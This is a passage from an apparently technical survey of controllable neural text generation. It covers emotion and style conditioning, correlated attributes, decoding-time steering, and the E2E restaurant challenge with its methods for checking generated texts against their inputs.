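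Snapshot learning improved every figure in the table except the success rate of the language model type with attention, which fell from 79.4% to 78.2%. It also removed most of the trade-off. The hybrid type's BLEU deficit against the language model type shrank from 1.5 points to 0.3, while its lead in task success grew from 1.6 percentage points to 2.7. Adding attention brought the hybrid type to 81.8%, the highest success rate.

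### An emotion that runs out

Snapshot labels require events that a program can find in the text, such as placeholders, but no placeholder marks an emotion. In *Emotional Chatting Machine*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2017) built ECM, a Chinese chatbot that takes a message and an emotion for the reply: like, happy, sad, disgust, angry or other. They had 4.4 million replies from the social network Weibo but no emotion labels for them, so they trained a classifier on about 23,000 hand-labelled sentences and used it to label the replies. The classifier was only 62.3% accurate on its test data.

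Each emotion has a learned vector that the decoder receives at every step, just like a speaker embedding. Zhou and colleagues were concerned that a constant signal might harm the grammar, and they cite psychological findings that emotional responses are short-lived. They therefore added an internal state $M_t$, a second vector that starts from learned values for the chosen emotion and then runs down:

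$$\begin{aligned}
v_t&=g^{r}_t\odot M_t\\
M_{t+1}&=g^{w}_t\odot M_t
\end{aligned}$$

The read gate $g^r_t$ controls how much of the state reaches the decoder at this step, and the write gate $g^w_t$ controls how much remains for later. The loss includes the term $\lVert M_n\rVert$, which penalises whatever remains after the last word.

This is close to the SC-LSTM, which also repeatedly shrinks the control input with a gate between 0 and 1 and penalises the remainder in the loss. But the SC-LSTM feeds whatever is left of the dialogue act to the cell at every step, while ECM has a separate read gate that can hold the emotion back at a neutral word without using it up. ECM also lacks the SC-LSTM's penalty for switching off too much at once, so only the word-prediction loss discourages the network from emptying the state at the first word.

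The larger difference is that a price slot is no longer needed once the reply has given the price, while a sad reply has no point at which the sadness has been fully expressed. It may contain one sad word, several or none, and the entries of $M_t$ have no assigned meaning, so they can't be used to check what has been expressed.

ECM's third component is a choice between two vocabularies. At each step the network computes a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 and gives each word the probability

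$$P(w)=\begin{cases}\alpha_t\,P_{\text{emotional}}(w)&\text{if } w \text{ is an emotional word}\\(1-\alpha_t)\,P_{\text{neutral}}(w)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha_t=0.3$, an emotional word that has probability 0.2 within its own vocabulary has an overall probability of 0.06. Another term in the loss trains $\alpha_t$ directly by rewarding a high value where the human reply has an emotional word.

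Zhou and colleagues compared ECM with a network that had only the emotion vector and with one that received no emotion input. They used the classifier to check whether each reply had the requested emotion. Three people also scored replies to 200 messages, giving 0 or 1 for emotion and 0 to 2 for content.

| System | Right emotion (classifier) | Emotion (people) | Content (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
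| No emotion input | 17.9% | 0.152 | 1.255 |
| Emotion vector only | 72.4% | 0.363 | 1.256 |
| ECM | 77.3% | 0.424 | 1.299 |

Most of ECM's control comes from its simplest component, the vector repeated at every step. The internal state and the separate vocabularies together add about 5 percentage points of accuracy, as measured by the classifier. Accuracy falls to 74.9% without the internal state and to 73.1% without the separate vocabularies. People also preferred ECM's replies to those of the vector-only network 56.9% of the time.

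The classifier detected the requested emotion in 77% of ECM's replies, but people detected it in only 42%. The two figures may not cover the same categories, since the human average leaves out "other". The classifier had also labelled the training data, so ECM learned to produce whatever the classifier associates with an emotion, including its mistakes. This would explain why the classifier's labels matched the requested emotion more often than they had matched human labels on real sentences.

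The human scores also vary widely between emotions. ECM scored about 0.70 for "like" and "happy", 0.31 for "sad", 0.22 for "angry" and 0.19 for "disgust". Its content scores for anger and disgust were lower than those of the network without emotion input, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a lack of training data. This may explain the result for anger, the smallest category, with about 235,000 replies. But disgust had 689,000, more than twice as many as happiness, so its low scores must have another cause, such as wrong labels or a lack of messages to which disgust is a natural response.

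Some of ECM's successes are also superficial. In reply to a message that a promise is what a cheater says to a fool, it wrote "I'm just a happy fool" when asked for happiness and "I am a sad fool" when asked for sadness.

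## Controlling several aspects of style at once (2017–2019)

Most of the generators described so far took one kind of instruction, such as an emotion, a length or a speaker, but a writer usually makes several such choices together. A film review, for example, can be short, enthusiastic, colloquial and about the acting. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) trained one network to follow six choices at once. Their model is simple and they published their labelling rules in full, so a reader can work out what the network could have learned from each label.

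### Six labels for every sentence

Ficler and Goldberg collected about a million reviews of 7,500 films from the website Rotten Tomatoes and split them into 2,773,435 sentences. Nobody labelled the sentences by hand. Two of the six attributes came from metadata. "Professional" is true if the reviewer is a critic by profession or has the site's title of "super-reviewer", and sentiment (positive, neutral, negative or none) follows from the reviewer's grade for the film. Simple rules computed the other four from the sentence itself:

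- Personal voice: the sentence contains "I" or "my".
- Descriptive: at least 35% of the words are adjectives.
- Length: up to 10 words, 11 to 20, 21 to 40, or more than 40.
- Theme: whichever of four word lists (plot, acting, production, effects) has the most words in the sentence, or "other" if none of them occurs.

These labels are rough. Each sentence gets the grade of its whole review, so one that praises the acting in a negative review is labeled negative. The word list for plot includes "scenery", and the one for effects includes "soundtrack" and "trailer".

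Each value of each of the six attributes has its own learned vector of 20 numbers, and the values can be combined in 640 ways. At every step, the LSTM receives the sentence's six attribute vectors concatenated with the word vector of 256 numbers, for a total of 376. The Speaker Model uses the same concatenation method, but with one large table of vectors instead of six small ones.

### Right labels, wrong labels and no labels

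The labels lowered perplexity on the test sentences from 24.4 to 23.3. That is a small gain, given that rules had computed four of the six labels from the same sentence the network was predicting. For example, the label for personal voice indicates that the sentence will contain a word like "I" or "my".

Instead of adding a control input, one can train a separate model for each kind of text, as in Oh and Rudnicky's travel system. Ficler and Goldberg compared the two approaches. They trained one unconditioned language model on impersonal sentences, a second on sentences that were both impersonal and positive, and so on, adding a restriction each time. They did this for four sets of attributes. The separate models did better than the single conditional model only with up to three restrictions, when many training sentences still met them all. With more restrictions, the separate models had too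 little data and the conditional model did better.

Next, they gave the trained model one wrong label and left the other five correct.

| Labels supplied | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All six correct | 23.3 |
| Sentiment reversed | 24.3 |
| None (a separate model without control inputs) | 24.4 |
| Professional reversed | 25.0 |
| Descriptive reversed | 27.2 |
| Personal voice reversed | 27.5 |

With a wrong label for personal voice, descriptiveness or professional style, the model did worse than the one without labels. With a wrong sentiment label, it still did slightly better than the one without labels, so sentiment influenced its word choices least. However, neutral and ungraded sentences have no opposite label to switch to, and if they stayed in the test, they made the effect look smaller.

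Wrong labels raise perplexity more than correct labels lower it, because perplexity rises sharply when a model gives a very low probability to a word that does occur. Suppose a model conditioned to avoid personal voice gives "I" a probability of 0.0001 where it would otherwise give 0.05. One occurrence of "I" then makes the sentence 500 times less probable, which raises the perplexity of a 20-token sentence by 36%. The large rise in perplexity for personal voice may therefore come almost entirely from two words.

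### Do the sentences match the request?

To test generation, Ficler and Goldberg drew 1,000 random sentences for each combination of labels in their development data and kept up to 100 of the most probable from each, which left 3,285 sentences. This selection probably makes the model seem better at following labels than it is, since the model tends to give low probability to sentences that contradict their labels.

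| Attribute | Who or what checked it | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Personal voice | Labelling rule | 100% when requested, 99.85% when not |
| Theme | Labelling rule | 91.7% (effects) to 99.9% (other) |
| Descriptive | Labelling rule | 85.7% when requested, 96% when not |
| Length | Labelling rule, with two words' tolerance | 97.4% to 99.8% |
| Professional | People choosing between two sentences | 72.1% |
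| Positive against negative | People choosing between two sentences | 86.3% |
| Negative against neutral | People choosing between two sentences | 69.7% |
| Positive against neutral | People choosing between two sentences | 63% |

For the last four rows, five people judged each pair and the majority decided, so guessing would give about 50%.

The rates near 100% are all for attributes that a program scored with the same rule that had produced the training labels, so they show that the network learned the rule, including its faults. With personal voice switched off, the network wrote that the storyline "had me laughing out loud". This counts as a success because the rule looks for "I" and "my" but not "me". When set to write descriptively, it called a film "full of stupid stupid and stupid stupid stupid stupid stupid". That sentence passes the 35% threshold because eight of its 19 words are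 adjectives.

The rates were lower for the attributes that people checked, partly because these attributes are harder. Some of the supposedly professional sentences, such as "Looking forward to the trailer," could have come from anyone. Another reason is that the labels for professional style and sentiment came from outside the sentence, so the network had no simple rule to learn.

A classifier trained on labelled text can overstate how well a system controls style, just as a labelling rule can, as the results of the emotional chatbot ECM had suggested. Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, trained a much larger chatbot, with 2.7 billion parameters, on conversations labelled with 217 styles. Their classifier found the requested style in 16.7% of the chatbot's replies but the correct style in only 13.0% of human-written replies. The scoring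 method also matters when comparing systems. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, re-scored twelve systems for controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, using the same test data and the same sets of classifiers. Most results were worse than the original papers had reported.

### A combination missing from the training data

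The main potential advantage of a shared network is that it can combine attributes that never appear together in its training data. Ficler and Goldberg tested this by removing all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot, then retraining the model. The remaining data still included 336,567 impersonal sentences about the plot and 477,738 personal sentences on other themes. When they requested personal sentences about the plot, every generated sentence contained "I" or "my", and 82.4% fitted the theme, compared with 97.8% for a model trained on all the data.

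So the network can combine attributes in a new way, but it missed the theme about eight times as often. The removal helps to explain this, because it linked the two labels. In the full data, about 18% of plot sentences were personal, close to the 20% in the corpus as a whole, so the labels were nearly independent. After the removal, no personal sentence was about the plot. Training could therefore make the vector for personal voice favour other themes, and at test time it worked against the vector for plot. Three of the four sentences that the paper prints from this test look like a compromise, because each has one word from the plot list and one from the acting list. One praises "the acting and script", and the other two mention the story and then someone's performance.

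In *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods still performed noticeably worse on attribute combinations that were missing from the training data. They deliberately withheld some combinations during training to teach the model to recombine attributes. This improved performance in 94.4% of cases, but by 3.64% at most.

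### A label brings its correlates

The conflict between personal voice and plot is an example of a general problem, which is that a style label can also affect content. The network learns what "professional" means only from sentences labelled as written by critics or by everyone else, and the loss rewards anything that makes each group's words easier to predict. That includes subject matter as well as vocabulary and sentence structure. Among the sentences that Ficler and Goldberg print for the professional setting, one recommends a film to fans of Bergman and another expresses admiration for the history of Denmark in the late nineteenth century. If critics write about different films from other reviewers, a network asked for a critic's style will also write about the kinds of films that critics review.

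Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, put this into a formula. Let $a$ be the requested attribute, such as positive sentiment, and $k$ something that varies with it in the data, such as the kind of business under review. A conditional language model learns

$$P(\text{text}\mid a)=\sum_k P(\text{text}\mid a,k)\,P(k\mid a)$$

The factor $P(k\mid a)$ carries the correlation. If nine out of ten positive reviews in the training data are about restaurants, the model should write about restaurants nine times out of ten when the user asks only for something positive. What the user probably wants is the effect of changing $a$ alone:

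$$P(\text{text}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_k P(\text{text}\mid a,k)\,P(k)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ comes from causal inference and means setting $a$ from outside instead of observing it. Setting $a$ this way leaves the overall distribution of $k$ unchanged, so if half of all reviews are about restaurants, half of the positive ones will be too.

Hu and Li tested this on Yelp reviews selected so that 90% of restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of other reviews were negative. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a pretrained language model, with sentiment as the control input. A classifier detected the requested sentiment in 79.1% of the output. Another classifier detected the type of business, which was a restaurant when the requested sentiment was positive, or another business when it was negative, in 78.7% of cases. With no link between the two, this figure would be 50%. The second classifier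 was 85% accurate on real reviews. If its errors were random, it would give about 78% for text with a true figure of 90%, so the model probably reproduced the whole correlation.

A model can reproduce more harmful correlations, such as those between gender and occupation. Hu and Li also used online biographies in which gender and occupation group matched 95% of the time. A model with gender as its only control input produced the matching occupations in 84.7% of cases.

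The text the model is responding to can cause a similar problem. *FAST* (2022) points out that if the context already hints at the attribute, the model can learn to rely on the context instead of the control input. It is then likely to do badly when a user requests an attribute that rarely occurs in that context. The problem remains when users ask current models for a style in plain words. When Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, asked for concise replies, a judge model rated them more expert than ordinary replies only 25.6% of the time.

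### Separating attributes with a discriminator

In *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tried to train a model to keep attributes separate. They started from a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a sentence into a vector $u$ and a generator (here an LSTM) learns to reconstruct the sentence from it. Training also keeps these vectors close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that the generator can later produce new sentences from randomly drawn vectors. The generator has a second input $c$, with separate entries for sentiment and tense. $c$ is meant to determine these two attributes, and $u$ everything else.

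Two extra terms in the loss push towards this division. They apply to sentences $\tilde G(u,c)$ that the generator writes itself during training:

$$L=L_{\text{VAE}}-\lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log D(c\mid\tilde G(u,c))\right]-\lambda_u\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log E(u\mid\tilde G(u,c))\right]$$

$L_{\text{VAE}}$ is the autoencoder's loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random $u$ and $c$. $D$ is a discriminator, a classifier that predicts the attribute from the text. The middle term rewards the generator when $D$ predicts the requested sentiment or tense. The last term measures how well the encoder $E$ recovers $u$ from the generated sentence. If switching the sentiment also changed the topic, $E$ would recover the wrong $u$ and the loss would rise. Hu and colleagues call this the independency constraint. They set both weights to 0.1.

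The middle term is hard to optimize because the generator chooses discrete words. A small change in the weights usually leaves the sentence unchanged, so the discriminator's output doesn't indicate which way to adjust them. Hu and colleagues therefore give the discriminator the softmax probabilities instead of the chosen word. They lower the temperature during training so that the probabilities approach a single choice.

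The discriminators also need few labels, and the labels for each attribute can come from a different data set. Hu and colleagues trained the generator on 1.4 million unlabelled sentences from film reviews. For tense they had no labelled sentences, only a list of 5,250 words and phrases such as "was" and "will be". The table compares their model with a similar autoencoder that had no discriminators, by how often a classifier found the requested sentiment in 30,000 generated sentences.

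| Sentiment labels used in training | With discriminators | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 2,837 sentences | 85.1% | 82.2% |
| 250 sentences | 70.7% | 67.9% |
| 2,700 single words | 70.1% | 66.0% |

These figures measure control, and the paper gives only examples for separation. With the constraint, switching the sentiment turned "the film is strictly routine!" into "the film is full of imagination." Without it, "the acting is bad." became "the movie is so much fun.", which also changes the subject. The paper also shows failures with the constraint, such as a sentence about a horrible actor whose positive version compares the actor with "a standup". All the sentences had at most 15 words. Ficler and Goldberg doubted that the method would scale, and presented their six attributes and unrestricted lengths as evidence for the simpler approach.

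A discriminator trained on correlated data can even strengthen the correlation. In the Yelp data, restaurant words are good evidence of a positive review, so the discriminator rewards the generator for writing about restaurants. Hu and Li tested a version of their model with the discriminator but no counterpart to the independency constraint. Its control accuracy rose from the plain model's 79.1% to 91.1%, but the match between sentiment and kind of business also rose, from 78.7% to 89.2%, which measuring control alone would have missed.

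Their full model reached 96.3% control and reduced the match to 59.8%. During training, it rewrites sentences to have the opposite sentiment, and the loss penalises any change in the inferred background, including the kind of business when that is labelled. When generating, it draws the background independently of the sentiment, as in the second formula. It needed category labels for less than 2% of the reviews, but someone first had to suspect that the kind of business was correlated with sentiment, and real data contain many correlates that nobody has thought to label. On the biographies, the match fell from 84.7% to 62.4%, but the perplexity of the generated text under another language model rose from 17.0 to 32.0, a sign of less fluent writing.

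Other researchers tried to remove the attribute from the sentence vector by training the encoder so that a discriminator could not detect it. Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) tested such a model in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*. At the strongest setting, the discriminator's accuracy at detecting sentiment fell to 51.9%, close to chance, but a new classifier trained on the same vectors reached 85.2%. Training had made the sentiment undetectable to the original discriminator without removing it from the vectors. The researchers then dropped the adversarial training and trained a network to rewrite a review with random attributes and to restore the original from the rewrite. This network produced better rewrites with several attributes at once. A generator can therefore follow a control input even if the rest of its input still reveals the old attribute, as long as it learns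 to give the control input priority.

### Controlling the grammar and fixing the content

Another way to separate style from subject matter is to define style without reference to topic. Gero, Kedzie and colleagues (2019) did this in *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation*, drawing on the statistical study of authorship, which relies more on words such as "the", "of" and "but" than on topics. Given text from pulp science fiction, philosophy books and gothic novels, a classifier identified the correct genre 75% of the time, even when placeholders replaced every noun, verb and adjective.

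The control input consists of 17 counts of features in the sentence to be written, including conjunctions, negations, first-person pronouns, punctuation marks and subordinate clauses. The decoder receives each count as a vector of 50 numbers at every step. A program removes everything on the word lists used for the counts, and an encoder reads the content words that remain. The network learns to rebuild the original sentence from the counts and the content words.

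To test the controls, Gero and colleagues changed one count at a time by up to three. The output had exactly the requested number of conjunctions in 93.6% of cases, of first-person pronouns in 79.5%, and of subordinate clauses in only 24.2%. Word lists define the conjunctions and pronouns, whereas the network has to build a clause across several words.

They also measured how often changing one control left the other 16 counts unchanged. Although the controls are narrow, this happened in less than a quarter of cases for every control, and in 11.4% for conjunctions. Some of these side effects are unavoidable. "She" is both a female pronoun and a third-person pronoun, so adding it raises both counts. Grammar also links some counts, since an extra conjunction needs something to join.

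To move a sentence into another genre, a program finds real sentences of that genre with the same length and the same numbers of nouns, verbs and adjectives, and copies their 17 counts. The paper reports that the results fool a style classifier 84% of the time, but this figure covers only the best of 16 versions of each sentence, as picked by the same classifier. The rate was 41.3% over all versions and 38.2% for the version that the generator ranked first. A simpler network with one learned vector per genre did slightly better on both measures (42.4% and 42.9%).

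Three doctoral students of English literature recognised the genre of real sentences at least 80% of the time, but they chose the intended genre of rewritten sentences only 17% to 24% of the time. Guessing among the three genres would give 33%. They did worse than that because they judged by the content, which still belonged to the original genre. Gero and colleagues call this the "vampires in space" problem, since a mention of a vampire gives away the original genre whatever pronouns the sentence uses. The rewriting also damaged the sentences. For example, a philosophical remark about the desire for exclusive markets became "i am a desire of your exclusive markets" in gothic style.

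Their experiment shows a drawback of removing the correlates. Readers recognise science fiction partly by its spaceships, so if a control leaves the spaceships out, readers no longer call the output science fiction. Whether a correlate is a fault or part of the style depends on what the user wants and cannot be determined from the training data.

### A trained input or reweighted words

A program can also steer a generator without any labels, by raising or lowering the scores of certain words as it writes. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, compared this with a trained control input in a chatbot for small talk, an LSTM that had a few written sentences about its own character to draw on. The trained input was a vector of 10 numbers that the decoder received at every step. The alternative, weighted decoding, adds a term to the score of each candidate word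 $w$ during beam search:

$$\log P(w\mid w_{<t},x)+\sum_i \omega_i f_i(w)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $f_i$ measures a property of the word, such as its rarity, and $\omega_i$ is a weight that the operator sets. See and colleagues tried both methods on four attributes.

| Attribute | Trained input | Weighted decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Failed: too few repetitive replies in the training data | Worked |
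| Specificity (use of rare words) | Worked, over a narrow range | Worked over a wide range, but with nonsense at the extremes |
| Relatedness to the user's last message | Hardly any effect | Worked, but high weights gave lists of related words |
| Asking questions | Worked: from 1.4% to 97.7% of replies | Worked in part, with side effects |

Through the trained input, the model could learn to control properties visible in the reply itself, such as a question mark, but not how the reply relates to the message before it. Weighted decoding can force any property that a program can compute for a single word. It works poorly for questions, because lowering the score of "how" also blocks "I'm learning how to knit", and raising the scores of question words can produce "Who? When? How?"

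The question control set how often the network asked questions over a conversation, but not when it asked them. At setting 7, for example, 70% of the training replies contained a question mark. Here too, controls interfered with each other. With the repetition penalty on, the highest setting produced questions in only 79.7% of replies, because the penalty also applied to word pairs such as "do you" and "what is". See and colleagues brought the rate back up to 99.5% by applying the penalty for repeated pairs only when choosing among finished replies.

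Specificity gives the clearest comparison of the methods' side effects. Word rarity ranges from 0 for the most common words to 1 for the rarest.

| Setting | Average rarity of words | Replies with a question |
|---|---|---|
| No control of specificity | 0.177 | 50.0% |
| Trained input, setting 7 | 0.216 | 16.5% |
| Weighted decoding, weight 4 | 0.212 | 45.5% |
| Human replies | 0.212 | 28.8% |

Both methods brought the chatbot to about the human level of word rarity, but the trained input also removed two thirds of the questions. At its highest setting, only 8.5% of replies contained one, probably because questions in small talk consist mostly of common words, so replies labeled "specific" are rarely questions. Weighted decoding uses no labels, so it doesn't learn this link. But it also doesn't check that the rare words make sense together, and at weight 8 the fluency rating fell from 3.53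 to 2.54 out of 4. Smith and colleagues later compared a trained input with a different way of steering during generation on their much larger chatbot. The trained input matched the requested styles best and ran much faster.

See and colleagues then had people chat with 28 versions of the chatbot, more than 100 people for each, and adjusted their ratings for how strict each person was. On a scale from 1 to 4, the uncontrolled chatbot scored 2.29 for how enjoyable it was to talk to, and a human partner scored 3.04. Controlling repetition alone raised the chatbot's score to 2.82. Adding the trained control of questions, at a rate of 65.7%, gave the highest score, 2.99, and adding weighted decoding for specificity instead gave 2.96. Controlling relatedness never helped. After comparing 100 examples themselves, See and colleagues expected a moderate weight on relatedness to make the chatbot seem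 more attentive, but the raters found it a slightly worse listener.

Repetition control thus accounts for most of the improvement, and perhaps nearly all. A version with only stricter repetition control scored 2.97, almost the same as the best version. See and colleagues discovered this only after building the question and specificity controls on the version with weaker repetition control. Specificity control has better support from a separate test in which people compared two conversations side by side. They found the chatbot with weight 4 more interesting than the one with only repetition control 75.5% of the time. The chatbot with the trained input at setting 7 used equally rare words, but they found it more interesting than the one with only repetition control 56.2% of the time.

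## Testing whether the text says what was asked: the E2E challenge and after (2017–2026)

Facts make a stricter test of a control input than style does, because it is easier to settle whether a text says that a restaurant is cheap than whether a review sounds professional or a chatbot is interesting. In 2017 researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh set up such a test, the E2E ("end-to-end") challenge. It was open to generators of every kind, and all teams worked with the same restaurant data. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser published the full results in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019).

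### The restaurant data

The control input is a list of slots and values, which the organisers call a meaning representation:

`name[The Wrestlers], priceRange[cheap], customerRating[1 of 5]`

The input works like the Cambridge group's dialogue acts, except that the act type never changes. For this input, one worker wrote "The Wrestlers offers competitive prices, but isn't rated highly by customers." The other five slots are venue type, cuisine, area, a nearby landmark and whether the place suits families.

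Crowd workers wrote 51,426 texts for 6,039 inputs, about ten times as many texts as in the Cambridge restaurant data. For a fifth of the collection, they saw icons on a map instead of words, because pictures had led to more natural and varied phrasing in a trial. All 630 test inputs were new, even with the restaurant names removed. They were also longer than the training inputs, averaging 6.9 slots against 5.5.

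The organisers asked workers to mention every slot but did not penalise them for skipping one. When they checked 50 pairs of input and text by hand, 11 texts left something out and 9 added something. The same check on the Cambridge data found no omissions and 3 additions.

### Natural or correct

Seventeen institutions submitted 62 systems. Human judges compared the 20 that the teams named as their main entries, along with the organisers' baseline, TGen. Twelve of the 20 were recurrent encoder–decoders, and the rest included SC-LSTMs, handwritten rules and templates.

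Crowd workers ranked five outputs at a time. They saw the input next to the texts when ranking "quality", but only the texts when ranking "naturalness", where they judged whether a native speaker could have written them. The organisers also computed BLEU and four other measures of word overlap, and wrote a script that searches each text for phrases expressing each slot. The last two columns of the table come from this script. Systems share a range of ranks when the judgements did not clearly separate them.

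| System | Method | BLEU | Quality rank (of 21) | Naturalness rank | Texts with omissions | Texts with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | Encoder–decoders with slot check | 66.2 | 1 | 2–3 | 8% | 5% |
| TUDA | Handwritten templates | 56.6 | 2–4 | 5–10 | 0% | 0% |
| TGen | Encoder–decoder with classifier check | 65.9 | 3–6 | 4–8 | 18% | 5% |
| ZHAW2 | SC-LSTM | 60.0 | 6–8 | 13–17 | 21% | 4% |
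| FORGe3 | Templates extracted from the training texts | 46.0 | 15–16 | 20–21 | 58% | 3% |
| Chen | Encoder–decoder, no check of finished texts | 58.6 | 20–21 | 2–4 | 89% | 1% |
| Sheff2 | Plain encoder–decoder | 54.4 | 20–21 | 1 | 94% | 6% |

The plain encoder–decoder Sheff2 won on naturalness but tied for last on quality. Its texts averaged 17 tokens, compared with 24 for human texts. Judges rating naturalness did not see the input, so they could not notice omissions, and short sentences are less likely to sound awkward. Sheff2 and TUDA had nearly the same BLEU scores, although Sheff2 left something out of almost every text and TUDA never did. Across all systems, word-overlap measures correlated only weakly with human judgements (below 0.2).

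The organisers named SLUG the overall winner, but TUDA's templates came close on quality and made no errors that the script could find. TUDA's score was perfect partly because it used few phrasings, which were easy for the script to match. It used only 57 different words in the whole test and SLUG only 74, compared with 542 in a sample with one human text per input. The accuracy of templates also depends on their source. FORGe3 extracted its templates from the workers' texts and probably copied some of their omissions.

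Crowd workers also looked for missing and added facts, and their error rates varied less between systems than the script's. They found errors in 26% of SLUG's texts and 26% of TUDA's, far more than the script did. For Sheff2, they found errors in 74% of texts, while the script found them in 95%. The organisers expected some noise in these ratings because they had not checked the workers' answers.

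All the encoder–decoders in the two lowest quality groups lacked a step that checks finished candidates against the input, while all the higher-ranked ones had one. The organisers concluded that this check is crucial, but the entries differed in many other ways, so the ranking alone can't prove it.

### Two ways to check a candidate

An encoder–decoder with attention can attend to any input slot before generating each word, but nothing ensures that it uses every slot exactly once. Beam search also tends to favour short texts, which may omit slots. Checking the candidates in the beam against the input can correct the selection if one of them covers every slot.

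SLUG relies on phrase matching. Juraska, Karagiannis and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Ensemble Model with Slot Alignment for Sequence-to-Sequence Natural Language Generation*, describe the procedure:

1. Three networks with different encoders each produce their ten most probable texts by beam search. Averaging the networks' predictions word by word had produced incoherent sentences, so the system pools their finished texts instead.
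2. A program called the slot aligner looks for each slot in each text. It uses a list of phrases from the training data, some handwritten rules (a currency symbol indicates the price) and a dictionary of related words, which links "pasta" to Italian food.
3. The system multiplies each candidate's probability score by $N/\bigl((N_u+1)(N_o+1)\bigr)$, where $N$ is the number of requested slots, $N_u$ the number not found and $N_o$ the number found but not requested.
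4. It outputs the candidate with the highest result.

One missing slot halves the score, and one missing slot plus one invented slot quarters it. The team also used the aligner to split longer texts into single sentences and pair each with the slots it expressed, which almost doubled the number of training examples.

TGen checks candidate texts with a trained classifier, as the first Cambridge system did with its convolutional network. In *Sequence-to-Sequence Generation for Spoken Dialogue via Deep Syntax Trees and Strings*, Dušek and Jurčíček (2016) trained a second LSTM to read a text and decide, for every slot value in the training data, whether the text expresses it. These decisions form a vector of zeros and ones. TGen builds the same kind of vector from the input, counts the entries that differ, and subtracts 100 times this count from the candidate's log-probability. A candidate with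 one apparent error would have to be $e^{100}$ times as probable as one with none to win, so probability effectively matters only between candidates with the same number of apparent errors.

In a sample of 42 sentences from an earlier and much smaller restaurant data set, Dušek and Jurčíček counted 37 errors with greedy decoding, 32 with beam search and 19 with beam search plus the classifier. Many of the errors replaced a value with a similar one. When the input specified a French restaurant by the river, the network's top candidate said the restaurant served Italian food, until the classifier ranked that candidate lower.

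### One wrong sentence, several scores

Given the input `name[Blue Spice], eatType[pub], area[riverside]`, a system might output "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." This sentence, an example from *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020), leaves out that Blue Spice is a pub and adds that children are welcome. The table compares it with a correct sentence, "There is a riverside pub called Blue Spice". The comparison assumes that each check recognises the phrases and that the only human reference is "Blue Spice is a pub in the riverside area".

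| Measure | Wrong sentence | Correct sentence |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 25 | 0 |
| Slot error rate | 67% | 0% |
| SLUG's factor (higher is better) | 0.75 | 3 |
| TGen's penalty (lower is better) | 200 | 0 |

BLEU scores the wrong sentence higher because "in the riverside area" matches the reference word for word, while the correct sentence shares no three-word sequence with the reference. More references would reduce this effect, and the challenge had several for most inputs. A judge rating naturalness would have no reason to object to either sentence.

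### Was the model or the data at fault?

If about two in five training texts do not match their inputs, a network that omits facts may be imitating its examples. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, tested this by cleaning the data. They kept the workers' texts and used a slot-matching script to change the inputs to match. For example, one input placed a coffee shop called Cotto at the riverside with prices below £20, but one of its texts placed Cotto in the city centre and left out the price. The script changed the area and deleted the price from the input. It also made mistakes, such as deleting a price that the text did mention because it did not recognise "a price range of £20". In a hand check of 200 cleaned pairs, 19.5% still had some error.

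They then trained the same generators on the original and the cleaned data and tested them on the challenge's original inputs. The slot error rates below also count wrong values.

| Generator | Original training data | Cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|
| TGen without a check | 15.94% | 0.97% |
| TGen with its classifier | 4.27% | 0.12% |
| TGen with the slot-matching script as the check | 1.80% | 0.03% |
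| SC-LSTM | 31.51% | 29.37% |

The first three rows use the same generator settings, so they give the controlled comparison that the challenge lacked. On noisy data, the classifier removed almost three quarters of the errors, and a more accurate check removed more. Cleaning the data helped more than either check. Even with no check, the network trained on clean data made fewer errors than any version trained on noisy data. Adding the classifier barely changed BLEU, from 66.4 to 66.2, so BLEU alone would not have shown the drop in errors.

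The same script cleaned the data and counted the errors, so the networks could have learned to produce text that passed the script without matching the input. A hand check makes this unlikely. In 100 outputs from TGen with its classifier, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser found 22 missing slots after training on the original data and none after training on the cleaned data. The script was wrong about only 2 of the 400 outputs checked by hand.

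Correcting only the omissions in the training data cut the unchecked network's error rate to 2.61%, while correcting only the additions left it at 13.09%. The networks also omitted facts far more often than they added them, although the training texts did both. This is probably because workers added many different things, so no single addition became probable enough for the search to select it.

Cleaning also made the training inputs more varied. Eight texts that once shared an input might now have several different ones, and the number of distinct inputs rose from 4,862 to 8,362. Part of the gain could come from this variety. Results from Kedzie and McKeown (2019), in *A Good Sample is Hard to Find*, also suggest that variety helps. They added machine-made pairs of new inputs and texts to the training data. Even simple encoder–decoders with greedy decoding then produced texts as correct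 as those of the best systems, so most of the encoder–decoders' errors had come from the data.

The SC-LSTM's result is hard to explain, since its error rate had been below 1% on the Cambridge data and cleaning the E2E data barely helped it. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser suspect that it needs placeholders for more of the slots. Its reading gate is probably not the cause, because the challenge entry ZHAW2 used the same kind of cell on the same data, and the script found no error in 76% of ZHAW2's texts. If each of the other texts had one error, only 3% to 4% of slots would be wrong.

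### Checking by textual inference

A slot-matching script needs new patterns for every domain and every unexpected phrase. Dušek and Kasner replaced the patterns with a general language model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. They used the model RoBERTa without training it further on restaurants. Their method has three steps:

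1. A simple template turns each fact into a sentence, such as "Blue Spice is a pub."
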